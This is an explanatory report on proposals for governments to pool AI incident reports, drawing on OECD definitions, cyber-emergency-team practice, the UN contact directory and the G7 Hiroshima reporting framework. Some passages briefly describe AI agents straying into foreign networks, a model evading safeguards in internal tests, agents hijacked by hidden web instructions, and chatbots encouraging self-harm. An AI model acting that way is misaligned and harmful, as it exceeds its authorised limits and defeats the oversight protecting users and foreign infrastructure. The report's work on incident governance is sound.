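# Proposals for governments to share AI incident reports internationally

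## What it means for governments to pool AI incident reports

International sharing of AI incident reports means that governments tell one another when an AI system has caused harm or come close to it. It is still mostly at the stage of proposals and early pilots. One reason to share is that a small number of developers build the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI, and offer them in many countries at once, so a fault found in South Korea probably exists in Brazil too. Without sharing, the Brazilian government would usually learn of the Korean case late, from the press or the company. The nuclear industry faced a similar problem decades ago. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count three separate reporting systems at the International Atomic Energy Agency alone, for power plants, fuel-cycle facilities and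 research reactors.

Governments pool AI incident reports when several of them put their reports into a common store or exchange, where each can learn from all of them. This is more ambitious than incident notification, in which one government promptly tells another about a single event. The first arrangements are recent. In 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, published a standard set of fields for describing an AI incident. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel in September 2026, and other governments tried voluntary pilots and declarations that autumn.

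### Incidents, hazards and near misses

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) contains the definitions that the OECD still uses. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use (including deliberate misuse) or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm may be injury to people's health, including their mental health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not yet done so.

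Suppose a chain of pharmacies uses an AI system to read doctors' handwriting, and the system sometimes drops a decimal point, so that 1.0 milligram becomes 10. That fault is a hazard from the day the chain installs the software, even if nobody knows about it. If a pharmacist sees a label for ten times the usual dose and stops it at the counter, this is a near miss, an event that almost caused harm and revealed a failure that could recur. If nobody catches the error, and a customer takes the tablets and spends two nights in hospital, this is an AI incident. If the customer dies, it is a serious incident in the OECD's terms.

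Perset and Aranda class near misses as hazards, since nobody came to harm. Wei and Heim class them as incidents, and the editors of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a non-profit, also accept "near harm" events. A treaty that required governments to share "incidents", using the OECD's definition, would not cover the pharmacist's catch, even though it offered the same lesson as the hospital stay a week earlier. Perset and Aranda also let each jurisdiction decide what counts as serious, so two governments can disagree about whether the same event qualifies.

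### The path of a report

An AI incident report passes through several parties between the first witness and a foreign government, and each party knows a different part of what happened.

1. Someone notices. The customer knows about the hospital stay and the pharmacy knows about the label, but only the software's developer can find out why the decimal point vanished. With AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, the gap is wider. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools it used. Developers and the businesses that deploy agents hold most of this. Sometimes the developer is the one in the dark: Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, describe cases where a company sees its model help with a weapon,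 or discovers that someone has stolen the model, and has no view of the harm that follows outside its own systems.

2. The developer or a user reports to a public body. Which body depends on local law, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, set out. Once all its duties apply, the EU's AI Act will send serious incidents with high-risk systems to national authorities and those with the riskiest general-purpose models to the EU AI Office, with no mandate to bring the two streams together. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover a handful of frontier developers and only the gravest events. Mengesha and colleagues found no other mandate specific to AI incidents as of May 2026, although Wei and Heim also count a Chinese rule of 2023 under which AI services must report illegal content. The public body now has the company's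 account. The logs usually stay where they were.

3. That body assesses the report: did AI cause the event, how bad was it, could it happen elsewhere? It may go back to the company with questions. In an early American proposal, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, wanted a voluntary national hub whose staff could follow up credible reports and brief other departments, while only government agencies saw sensitive details of the systems. They put the cost at $10–25 million a year.

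4. The first government tells another. It chooses what to leave out, and may forbid the recipient to pass the rest on. The second government therefore holds a summary of a summary. It does know one thing that the sender cannot easily find out, which is whether its own pharmacies run the same software.

5. Lessons come back. The second government checks, perhaps finds three more wrong labels, and reports them. With four cases instead of one, the first government can press the developer for a repair and warn others. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, give this as the purpose of a common format: to learn from harms found elsewhere in the world and stop them from happening again.

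The private company that knows the cause of an incident is therefore near the start of the reporting path, while those who can protect people in other countries are near the end. A government can share only the information it has obtained.

### Information sharing, incident reporting and incident response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that discussions of pooling incident reports often conflate. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange in which companies, researchers and governments all give and receive safety knowledge. Incident reporting is formally notifying a designated authority of a specific event that has met set criteria. Reports normally go only from industry to government, within a deadline, and are often required by law. Incident response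 is containing the event and recovering from it in real time, usually led by the developer's own teams.

In the pharmacy case, warning other pharmacies that decimal points go missing is sharing, telling the regulator about the patient in hospital is reporting, and switching the software off is response.

The Frontier Model Forum presented the same scheme on 14 May 2026 at a workshop on AI incident management held by NIST, the US standards agency. The forum's members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the companies subject to reporting duties. Its advice suits them, since it favors narrow definitions for compulsory reports and voluntary channels for near misses. Even so, its argument that companies will say less in a sharing group if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report is worth considering. The forum also warns that being able to receive reports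 doesn't mean being able to act on them, which is a real concern for a small government that receives a notice about a model it has never tested.

NIST's own speakers, Raunak and Cihon (2026), divided incidents differently in *AI Incident Management*. They proposed one category for attacks on AI systems, such as theft of a model or poisoning of its training data, and another for harm from misuse or malfunction, such as help with a bioweapon or a failure in critical infrastructure, and planned separate guidance for each. This division may matter more for international exchange than the forum's scheme, because computer emergency response teams already share information about cyberattacks across borders and can use the same channels to report attacks on AI systems, while incidents like the mislabelled tablets have no such channel.

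Neither scheme directly addresses what one government owes another. In the forum's comparison, reports go only from industry to authorities. A notification between governments resembles incident reporting because a specific event triggers it. Pooling is closer to information sharing and depends just as heavily on trust.

### Three purposes that pull apart

Proposals for international exchange tend to promise several benefits from one mechanism. Three of them make quite different demands, as this rough comparison shows.

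| Purpose | Speed | Detail | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from many cases | Weeks or months | Causes, circumstances, extent of use; names can go | As many countries as possible |
| Warning of a live danger | Hours or days | What to look for and what to switch off | Governments that can act where the system runs |
| Keeping an accident from looking like an attack | Minutes or hours | Little about the technology; an authoritative word on who was behind it | States that might retaliate, rivals included |

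To learn from pooled incident reports, governments need many reports and enough context to interpret them. Mengesha and colleagues note that a raw count of incidents combines how readily people report, how widely they use the systems, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. A government that receives forty foreign reports about prescription software cannot tell whether the software is getting worse unless it also knows how many prescriptions the software processed. Governments also need candid reports. Wei and Heim examined reporting in nine safety-critical American industries and found that a system rarely succeeds at both learning and holding companies to account, because people who fear a fine do not volunteer their mistakes. Regulators in those industries often run several systems; the US aviation authority has at least eight voluntary ones for different groups of staff.

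A warning has to go out before anyone understands the cause of an incident. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that deadlines which assume a finished analysis produce premature and unreliable reports, so the sensible response is to send a short first notice and follow it with the analysis. The warning also has to go out before harm is proven. If a developer sees its model give real help to someone building a weapon, a warning is most useful before the weapon exists, and it will have lost most of its value by the time a government can confirm the harm.

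The third purpose is to clarify intentions. For example, a company might set an AI agent to probe the company's own network for weaknesses, and the agent might stray into the control system of a power company abroad. The foreign government would see an intrusion from another country's servers and have to decide quickly whether a hostile state was behind it. It would need a message from someone with authority saying that nobody ordered the intrusion and that the company is shutting the agent down, not 29 fields of structured data. But a government that had ordered the intrusion would send the same message. The message therefore needs backing, such as the sender's record of honest messages or a fact the other government can check for itself, like the minute at which the intrusion will stop.

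Rules written for the first two purposes can miss the risk that another state will mistake an incident for an attack. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding when an incident calls for international action. These cover cause, severity, spread across borders and whether the damage is permanent, but not the risk of such a mistake, which could do the most harm when military systems are involved. When the researchers tried the criteria on ten cases, an incident of military AI targeting failed the scope test because existing regulations exclude military uses.

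A single channel would struggle to serve all three purposes. Governments would learn the most from accounts of how an agent got past its safeguards, but they would be least willing to share those accounts with rivals. A channel for preventing misunderstandings has to include those rivals. One institution could run several channels, as the IAEA does, provided each has its own members and rules.

### Why press-based databases do not fill the gap

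Governments can already consult large public collections of AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues report that, by mid-2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The AIAAIC Repository is a third, similar collection. All three draw on published news reports, according to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026).

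The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how the largest of them works. A commercial service gathers more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter. The process runs daily and covers events from one to four days earlier. The OECD does not check the facts in the articles, and it acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only some of what happens.

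The monitor is days behind the newspapers as a source of live warnings, and the newspapers are behind the developer. It also lacks the evidence about causes that governments need to learn from incidents. Ezell and colleagues note that public databases usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. That reasoning can show how an attacker's hidden instruction influenced the agent. A newspaper story also can't substitute for a foreign government's own assurance that an intrusion was an accident.

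Incomplete coverage is a more serious weakness, especially for frontier AI. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between an event and a database entry. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause and make a record that survives. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident. Dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer passes these filters easily. But when a developer catches its own model evading a safeguard in internal tests, there is no victim, police file or lawsuit to attract a journalist, so the event stays inside the company unless the company chooses to disclose it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that media-based databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies, which makes them a poor guide to failures elsewhere.

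Even the counts need careful interpretation. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged American users to harm themselves, or failed to discourage them. They found twelve matching entries for 2025, which they estimated represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Three of the twelve were composite stories about a wider pattern. They still use such databases to set a minimum, since the true number of harms cannot be lower than the number recorded, and that seems a fair use. Croxton and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2024, judging the databases better suited to public accountability than to government work.

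McGregor (2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database, writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that he always expected companies and governments to collect and share incidents, but that after eight years this has not happened as he had hoped. He blames liability for the companies' part in this, since a plaintiff's lawyer can demand in court a company's frank internal account of what went wrong. He says governments find it politically hard to gather data that could increase the legal exposure of powerful firms. He advises them to begin with security incidents, where they have decades of practice in exchanging reports, and to widen the scope later.

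## How national cyber emergency teams came to share incidents, from 1988 to today

McGregor wants governments to build on decades of practice that go back to 2 November 1988. That day Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine across the early internet. *Morris Worm 1988*, published by bad.technology, puts the number of infected computers at about 6,000, roughly a tenth of those connected. The worm multiplied so fast that infected machines had no capacity left for anything else, though Morris had not written it to destroy data.

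DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, responded by backing a permanent team at Carnegie Mellon University, the CERT Coordination Center. Houle (2007), in *FIRST*, describes its work as responding to incidents, coordinating the repair of software flaws and issuing technical warnings. The US energy department soon had its own team, and others followed, each with its own funding and reporting rules. The teams worked together badly, and in 1990 they created the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) to deal with the problem. According to FIRST, language, time zones and differing conventions had got in the way, and another worm, WANK, made this obvious in October 1989.

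FIRST had members in Europe by 1992, according to BCS's *Transforming cyber incident response*. Houle counted 188 members in 41 countries in 2007. By January 2026 there were more than 820 teams in over 110 countries, according to SecurityBrief US's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026). The early exchange had worked because people knew one another, which became harder as FIRST grew. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), a history of the field up to 2005, describes a tight-knit community that struggled to keep up with disruptions and could not easily trust newcomers.

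FIRST is an association of teams rather than of states, and Google and Airbus belong to it alongside national CERTs. *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (Dominioni and Hinkel, 2025) points out that no global network exists for national teams alone. (CSIRT, for computer security incident response team, is the more general name for a CERT.) National teams also meet in regional groups, such as APCERT in the Asia-Pacific, the CSIRTAmericas network and the EU's CSIRTs network. In South-East Asia, national teams have met twice a year since 2020 to discuss incidents and threats. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil, 2025) reports that a regional CERT is in preparation there, which Singapore will fund and host. The fastest and most confidential exchanges usually take place between two countries that already trust each other and have signed a memorandum.

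### One exchange between two national teams

Suppose three hospitals in Ghana find their computers locked and call the national CERT. Its analysts copy the malicious program and find that it gets its instructions from a rented server in Malaysia. They record the server's address, the time of the first connection and the program's hash, a short string of characters that identifies the file. Security staff call these details indicators, and none of them includes the name of a hospital or patient.

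The Ghanaian team now needs to call someone in Malaysia. It may know a colleague there from a training course, which is often the quickest route, or it can look up the official contact in the UN directory described below. UN member states agreed on a procedure for such calls in 2023, which Pleil reproduces. The caller gives a name and affiliation, describes the incident as fully as possible, asks what the other side knows and says how urgent the matter is. The caller then proposes a channel for further discussion and names the agency that will lead it. The Malaysian official either answers at once or promises to look into it and estimates when they will reply.

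The Ghanaian team sends the indicators over the agreed channel, in a message labelled to limit who else may see it. The Malaysian team can act within minutes. It asks the hosting company to take the server offline, then searches Malaysian hospitals' network records for the same address and finds two machines that contacted it overnight. Staff disconnect both before the program locks them.

The next step is feedback, which is the easiest for busy teams to skip. The hosting company preserves the server's contents, and the Malaysian team finds in them a second address that the attackers were holding in reserve. The team sends this address to Ghana, where the hospitals block it. Both sides benefit, and Malaysia never has to learn which Ghanaian hospitals were hit.

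### What the Traffic Light Protocol permits

The label on the message comes from FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a four-colour scheme for marking how widely a recipient may share information. FIRST made the current version authoritative in August 2022. The amber label has a stricter variant. The labels might work like this in the Ghanaian case.

| Label | Who may see the information | What it might cover |
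|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only; in a meeting, the people in the room | The name of a hospital that is negotiating with the attackers |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Those in the recipient's own organisation who need to know | A fault in the hospitals' backup system that nobody has yet repaired |
| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus clients of the organisation who need to know | The server's address and the program's hash |
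| TLP:GREEN | The wider professional community, but no public channel | An account of how the attackers got in |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Advice to install a software update |

The amber label makes a warning useful across borders because the team that receives it can share it with its clients. FIRST defines clients as the people and bodies that receive security services from an organisation, which for a national team includes everyone it is responsible for protecting. The Malaysian CERT can therefore pass an address marked amber to every hospital in the country that needs it. If the Ghanaian team had marked the warning AMBER+STRICT, the Malaysian CERT could not have shared it outside its own organisation.

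A recipient who wants to share information more widely than the label allows must get explicit permission from the source, which can also add its own restrictions. This is a simple form of originator control, the rule that whoever supplies information keeps control over it, and the label fits in the subject line of an email. The sender is responsible for checking that recipients understand the rules. FIRST does not intend the labels to affect freedom-of-information law in any country. Compliance is voluntary, and the protocol sets no penalty for breaking a label. For a team that leaks an amber message, the main consequence will be that other teams share less with it later.

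### Tonga, and the evidence on who takes part

Governments rarely describe a real exchange of incident information in public, but Tonga did in July 2026, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. Its cabinet set up CERT Tonga in 2016, and the team spent the following years in a network of Pacific incident responders who share information and know one another personally. When attackers hit Tonga's health system in 2025, partners abroad quickly sent help, and Tonga later joined Australia and New Zealand in publicly naming those responsible.

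Tonga's delegate attributed this to relationships formed before the crisis. The account is plausible, but Tonga's government had every reason to praise its partners, and the delegate did not explain which team knew what on which day. The account therefore supports the claim that prior contact helps, but doesn't establish how much time it saved.

Between June and August 2025, Dominioni and Hinkel interviewed or surveyed staff of twelve national teams, including those of Canada, Japan, Russia, Mauritius and the Bahamas, along with three international bodies. They found that lack of trust was a problem everywhere, and a worse one between countries than within them. Some of the reasons are political, since a government may not want its team to help a state whose foreign policy it opposes. Others are mundane, such as the loss of relationships with counterparts abroad when the analyst who spent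 years building them changes jobs.

The interviews also suggest that some teams bargain. They share when they expect something in return, or answer a request for help only once the incident has begun to reach their own networks. This puts teams with little to offer at a disadvantage. Economists would worry about the opposite case, free-riding, in which members take the group's information and contribute none. Dominioni and Hinkel do not measure how common either is, and a sample of twelve teams would be too small to do so.

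As of August 2025, 96% of European countries had a national CERT, compared with 87% in Asia, 71% in the Americas, 59% in Africa and 43% in Oceania. A country without one can hardly contribute to incident sharing and may not receive warnings in a form it can use. Regional bodies sometimes step in. For example, the African Forum of Computer Emergency Response Teams can act as a team of last resort for networks in its region.

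Data quality suffers because teams classify incidents differently, work under conflicting privacy rules and sometimes rely on outdated tools. A request may also wait days while a country's ministries decide who should answer it. The brief recommends common templates and categories, and a multilingual desk for foreign requests. Governments would need similar arrangements to pool AI incident reports, but fewer of them have a body that could staff such a desk.

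### Eleven years to a UN contact list

The UN's directory of contact points is the most inclusive and most modest of these arrangements. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) traces it to a 2013 report by a group of government experts, which mentioned national contacts for use in a crisis. Another expert group proposed a directory in 2015. States agreed to establish it in 2022, and it opened on 9 May 2024.

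The UN directory took so long partly because governments disagreed about what they were creating. Several had early reservations, including the United States and China. These concerned sovereignty, the UN's budget and capacity, and overlap with existing networks. Later, some states resisted adding real-time information sharing or a way to settle disputes, and some objected to using the directory to pass political judgement on another country's conduct. Under the narrow design they settled on, the UN's disarmament office keeps a password-protected list of diplomatic and technical contacts, and states communicate outside it through channels they choose. They have agreed to keep what they exchange confidential and to share it with third parties only by mutual consent.

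More ambitious proposals did badly in the same negotiations. Some states wanted a separate measure on cooperation between CERTs, and others wanted one on the responsible disclosure of software flaws, but neither made the agreed list. A proposal for a common glossary met objections that it would take too long and fail, so states settled for voluntarily telling one another how they use technical terms. Exercises and test messages had attracted little support as separate measures, but states accepted them once their advocates presented them as ways to make the directory work. Anyone drafting an AI arrangement might likewise start with a directory of contacts.

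Pleil reports that 92 states had named contacts when the directory opened and about 120 by mid-2025, with some 300 officials on the list. UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* also gives a figure of more than 120, from an event in October 2025. Twice a year the disarmament office emails every contact and asks only for a reply confirming that they are there. Pleil gives the deadline as 48 hours, and Dominioni gives it as 24. In 2024 between 60 and 70% answered. If that rate still held across 120 states, roughly 70 to 85 of the UN's 193 members would reply.

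A directory of this kind is meant to do for every state what a hotline does for two, such as the United States and China. It is uncertain whether states will use it in a real emergency. Argentina's delegate told the July 2026 session that connection tests would not be enough, because states also have to trust the channel. Vanuatu complained that the same few officials often have to run the UN directory, a separate round-the-clock network under the UN cybercrime convention, the links between CERTs and the regional arrangements. It wanted guidance on which channel serves which purpose. An AI incident channel would give these officials another one to run. States also still have no agreed template for messages sent through the directory. The UN's new permanent forum on the subject, the Global Mechanism, can take this up in its working groups, which Global Partners Digital (2026) lists as starting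 on 7 December 2026.

### Sanctions and war

FIRST's founders were trying to overcome differences of language and time zone, but since 2019 politics has been the harder barrier. In September of that year, FIRST suspended the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on legal advice after a change in US export rules, according to FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei*. FIRST's director, Chris Gibson, argued at the time that everyone should try to limit the effect of sanctions on incident responders. TechNode (2019) noted that the suspension could leave Huawei's many users exposed, because it cut the company off from the threat intelligence that FIRST's members share.

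Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led to further suspensions. On 28 March, Kaspersky ICS CERT, the industrial security team of the Russian company Kaspersky, announced that FIRST had temporarily suspended its membership. The team objected in *Kaspersky's statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022) that the decision called into question the principle of trust on which the community depended. RU-CERT handles incidents for Russian internet users generally. In August 2026, TF-CSIRT, a European association of response teams, still listed RU-CERT's accreditation as suspended from 28 February 2022, four days after the invasion.

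It is less clear what FIRST itself did. CovertAction Magazine, a partisan outlet hostile to US policy, asserts that FIRST excluded the Russian and Belarusian CERTs. RU-CERT's TF-CSIRT entry still lists it as a full member of FIRST, but this may be out of date, since the entry's last listed change was in December 2021.

Russia has meanwhile put effort into the UN directory, from which no trade law or club committee can exclude it. At the July 2026 session, its delegation pressed for improvements to the directory and for legally binding agreements on information security, as the Russian association NAMIB reports in *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Russia's national team also took part in Dominioni and Hinkel's interviews in 2025. So Russian teams still have access to the diplomatic list, but find it harder to join the technical exchange that catches attacks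 early. In 2021, UN experts urged governments to keep politics out of the work of CERTs. The suspensions suggest that a technical network can't guarantee this when its members are subject to one side's laws.

### Which parts of the cyber model fit AI

Much of the system that cyber emergency teams use to share incidents could carry AI incident reports with little change. A contact list works for any kind of emergency. The Traffic Light Protocol governs who may read a message, regardless of its subject. However, the sender of an AI notice marked GREEN would need to define the "community" that may read it. Otherwise, FIRST tells recipients to assume the cybersecurity and defence community, and a health regulator might never see the notice.

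AI incidents can be harder to share this way because the message may contain less that the receiving government can use. In the Ghanaian case, the Malaysian team could use a server address without understanding the attack, and any competent analyst could take the malicious program apart to check the report. A message about the pharmacy software from the previous section, which sometimes drops a decimal point, would contain no address to block. The receiving government could have its pharmacies check every label by hand, which would be worth doing, but it couldn't tell which prescriptions were at risk until the developer found the cause.

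Reports about frontier models are even harder to check. Many of these models run on the developer's own computers, and the developer may have changed the model by the time a foreign official asks about it. The same prompt can also produce a different answer each time. If an official in Kuala Lumpur tries a reported prompt twenty times without trouble, the report may still be correct, because the fault may appear only once in a thousand attempts or only when the model has access to certain tools.

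This objection is sometimes too strong. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, any government with enough computing power can run the exact version involved. If the model is closed, a report could still give the version, the prompts and the number of failures in a given number of tries, and another government could ask the developer for access to repeat the test. But a prompt that reliably extracts help with a weapon, unlike a server address, would show anyone who sees it how to get that help. It is more like an unrepaired software flaw, and disclosure of such flaws is one of the subjects on which states at the UN failed to agree a common measure.

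A better reply to the objection is that many AI incidents are also cyber incidents. Someone who steals a model has to move the files through a network and leaves traces there. If a web page contains hidden instructions that hijack AI agents, a CERT can already circulate its address within hours, and recipients can block it without knowing why agents follow the instructions. An agent that breaks into a foreign company leaves log entries much as a human intruder does. FIRST already has a special interest group on AI security and plans to expand its work. For incidents like these, a new institution would mostly duplicate the existing network.

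In June 2026, McGregor recommended starting with security incidents, both because of this overlap and for a political reason. Governments have long coordinated the sharing of information about software flaws, for instance through the CVE system, a common catalogue that gives each flaw its own number. Companies broadly accept that this sharing serves them as well as the public, and it does not raise the fear of lawsuits that surrounds records of harm. In work for the OECD, he and Kathrin Grosse have also argued that the security and safety communities have different priorities and methods, and that imposing either one's rules on the other slows adoption. He therefore wants governments to label such collections as AI security-incident data, so that nobody mistakes them for a record of all AI harm. He thinks H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives also in June 2026, could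 connect the two fields. It would define terms ranging from vulnerabilities to catastrophes and open a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary steps.

This order of work seems right because the people and habits are already in place, but it is less certain that the wider system would follow. CERTs learn to spot and stop hostile activity, whereas the pharmacy case involves no attacker and needs someone who understands prescriptions and can demand answers from the developer. After a few years of exchanging malicious addresses, the Ghanaian team would know whom to call in Malaysia about the missing decimal point, but the Malaysian CERT might have no authority over pharmacies.

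## The G7 code of conduct and the OECD reporting frameworks, 2023 to 2026

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, started its work on AI with a code of conduct for companies, whereas cyber emergency teams started by exchanging incidents and worked out the rules as they went. In May 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in response to the spread of generative AI. That October it issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which lists 11 voluntary actions, three of which bear directly on incidents.

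Under Action 4, which goes furthest, developers of advanced AI should move towards "responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents" with one another. Governments are one of several partners listed, alongside industry, civil society and academia. The information includes evaluation reports, safety and security risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Developers should also share it with "relevant public authorities, as appropriate", while protecting intellectual property.

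Under Action 2, companies should monitor their systems after release for incidents and misuse, make it easy for users and outside researchers to report problems, for instance by paying bounties, and keep records of the incidents they hear about. Under Action 3, they should publish a transparency report with every significant new release. The suggested contents are test results, limitations and an assessment of the system's risks. A company knows most of this at launch, so it could publish every recommended report without describing any incidents.

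Suppose the pharmacy software from the first section runs on a large general-purpose model, and the Canadian company that built the model finds out why the decimal points vanish. Under the code, the company should fix the fault, keep a record and share what it has learned as appropriate. But the code names no office to receive the report and sets no deadline or minimum level of harm for reporting. The company could describe the fault to a rival developer, tell no government and still reasonably argue that it had followed Action 4. If it did tell the Canadian government, the code would not require Canada to tell Japan.

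The governments committed themselves to little. The code reminds states that they must respect human rights law, and the governments promised only to develop ways of monitoring whether companies follow the code. This was partly deliberate, since the G7 offered the code as interim guidance while governments worked on more detailed rules, and let each jurisdiction apply it in its own way. Still, the seven governments already work closely together and could easily have exchanged a list of contact offices, one for each country.

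### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, G7 ministers committed themselves to monitoring how organisations follow the code. A G7 working group under Italy's presidency then asked the OECD to find a suitable mechanism, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). After a pilot in summer 2024, the OECD launched the Hiroshima reporting framework in February 2025, a questionnaire in which an organisation describes how it follows the code. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, count 39 questions in seven sections, which cover identifying risks, managing them, transparency, governance and incident management, the labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society.

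The original form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has questions about incidents in three sections. In the section on identifying risks, companies answer a yes-or-no question about whether they use incident reports, including reports from other organisations. They also explain whether outsiders can report incidents to them and whether they reward people for doing so. The section on managing risks has a question about how they deal with incidents after release. The governance section has three more, on whether the company documents its response to incidents, how it shares information about them, and whether it reports them publicly. None of the 39 questions calls for a description of an actual incident or the number of incidents in a year.

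A company files its answers online and attests that they are accurate to the best of its knowledge. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the secretariat then checks that the company is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but does not assess whether the answers are true. The OECD publishes the answers in full under the company's name and lists the company as a participant. It can remove a company that stops reporting for more than a year, or whose conduct turns out not to match its answers, though someone outside the secretariat would normally have to discover the mismatch.

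The OECD also tells companies to leave out anything confidential, proprietary, personal or otherwise sensitive. That is sensible for a public website, but it keeps the most useful incident reports out of the framework. A company could not include, for example, the prompt that makes a model help with a weapon or the medical records of a patient who took the wrong dose. A government that wanted such details would have to get them some other way.

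### The 2026 revision

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, alongside a G7 ministers' meeting in Paris, after organisations from seven countries had tried it out. The OECD (2026) wanted to attract smaller companies in particular, so the new form has simpler questions and marks which ones suit model developers, companies that build applications, or companies that only use AI. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications notes in a guide for companies that the sections are unchanged but many answers are now multiple choice.

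The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* improves some of the questions on incidents. It replaces a yes-or-no question about using incident reports with an open one, in which companies describe how they use reports after deployment, including those from other organisations, to spot new problems, update their risk assessments and trigger repairs. Companies also fill in a table showing which groups, such as public authorities, customers, researchers and the media, can use their reporting mechanisms, and whether each group has access always or only when relevant.

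This table has one row for public authorities in general and another for supervisory authorities, such as data protection regulators. Neither row separates the company's own government from foreign ones, so a company that deals only with its home regulator ticks the same box as one that deals with regulators in ten countries. The company could explain the difference in the free text that follows, where the OECD also asks for web links and details on how to submit a report. Those links may be the most practical part for a foreign official, because they form a partial directory of whom to contact at each company.

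### Who has taken part

By 30 November 2026, the OECD's website listed 25 reports for 2025 and 35 for 2026. French organisations accounted for much of the growth, filing none in 2025 and ten in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency. Japan had eight and the United States seven. Two G7 members, Britain and Italy, had none in either year.

The list includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea. One American entry in each year is unnamed. The 2025 one is probably Google's, since the OECD (2025) mentions Google among that year's participants. The list doesn't name Meta, xAI (the developer of Grok) or any Chinese developer in either year. Bogen and colleagues explain that participants must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has signed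 up to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China is in none of these groups. Only a handful of the 60 filings matter for pooling reports about frontier AI, and some of the companies that a government would most want to hear from are missing.

More organisations have pledged to report than have done so. At the launch of version 2.0, the OECD named about 55 organisations that had promised to complete the new form, while the Japanese ministry gives the total as 57. Six months later, about 20 of those named had a 2026 report online. The French developer Mistral had pledged but not yet reported. Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had filed nothing new, including Amazon and SoftBank, which had both pledged to do so. The OECD accepts reports all year, so some of the missing reports may be late.

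### Three developers on their own incidents

Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic answered the same questions about incidents in the reports they filed in April 2025, but a foreign government could learn much more from some of the reports than from others.

Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission gave the most detail. The company says it reviews every incident afterwards, sorts the necessary repairs by severity and has a dedicated team follow the more urgent ones until they are complete. When it confirms a fault in one AI service, it opens parallel cases for other services that use similar models. Governments would like to do something similar for one another on a larger scale. Microsoft also says that all its incidents in 2024 involved people trying to misuse its products or get past their security, and that none came from an AI malfunction or ordinary use.

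That last statement is the closest any of the three comes to incident data, but it is hard to use because Microsoft does not give the number of incidents or say how serious an event must be to count as one. If a chatbot gave a customer harmful medical advice, the event could fall below Microsoft's threshold and still meet the OECD's definition of an AI incident. Microsoft does describe one case, in which an international group collected customers' login details from public websites, used them to get into AI services, altered what the services could do and resold access with instructions for making illicit content. Microsoft cut off the group's access and sued. The case became public in January 2025, when an American court unsealed the complaint, so an official in another country could have learned of it from court records.

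OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives a more general account. OpenAI logs significant incidents, looks for their root causes and keeps the records for its auditors. It informs customers and partners directly and occasionally publishes a blog post. Anthropic wrote the least, and almost every answer in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refers the reader to a section of its website, which the company can change at any time. On sharing incidents, Anthropic adds only that it has signed an agreement with other members of the Frontier Model Forum to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. Microsoft cites the same agreement, which does not include governments.

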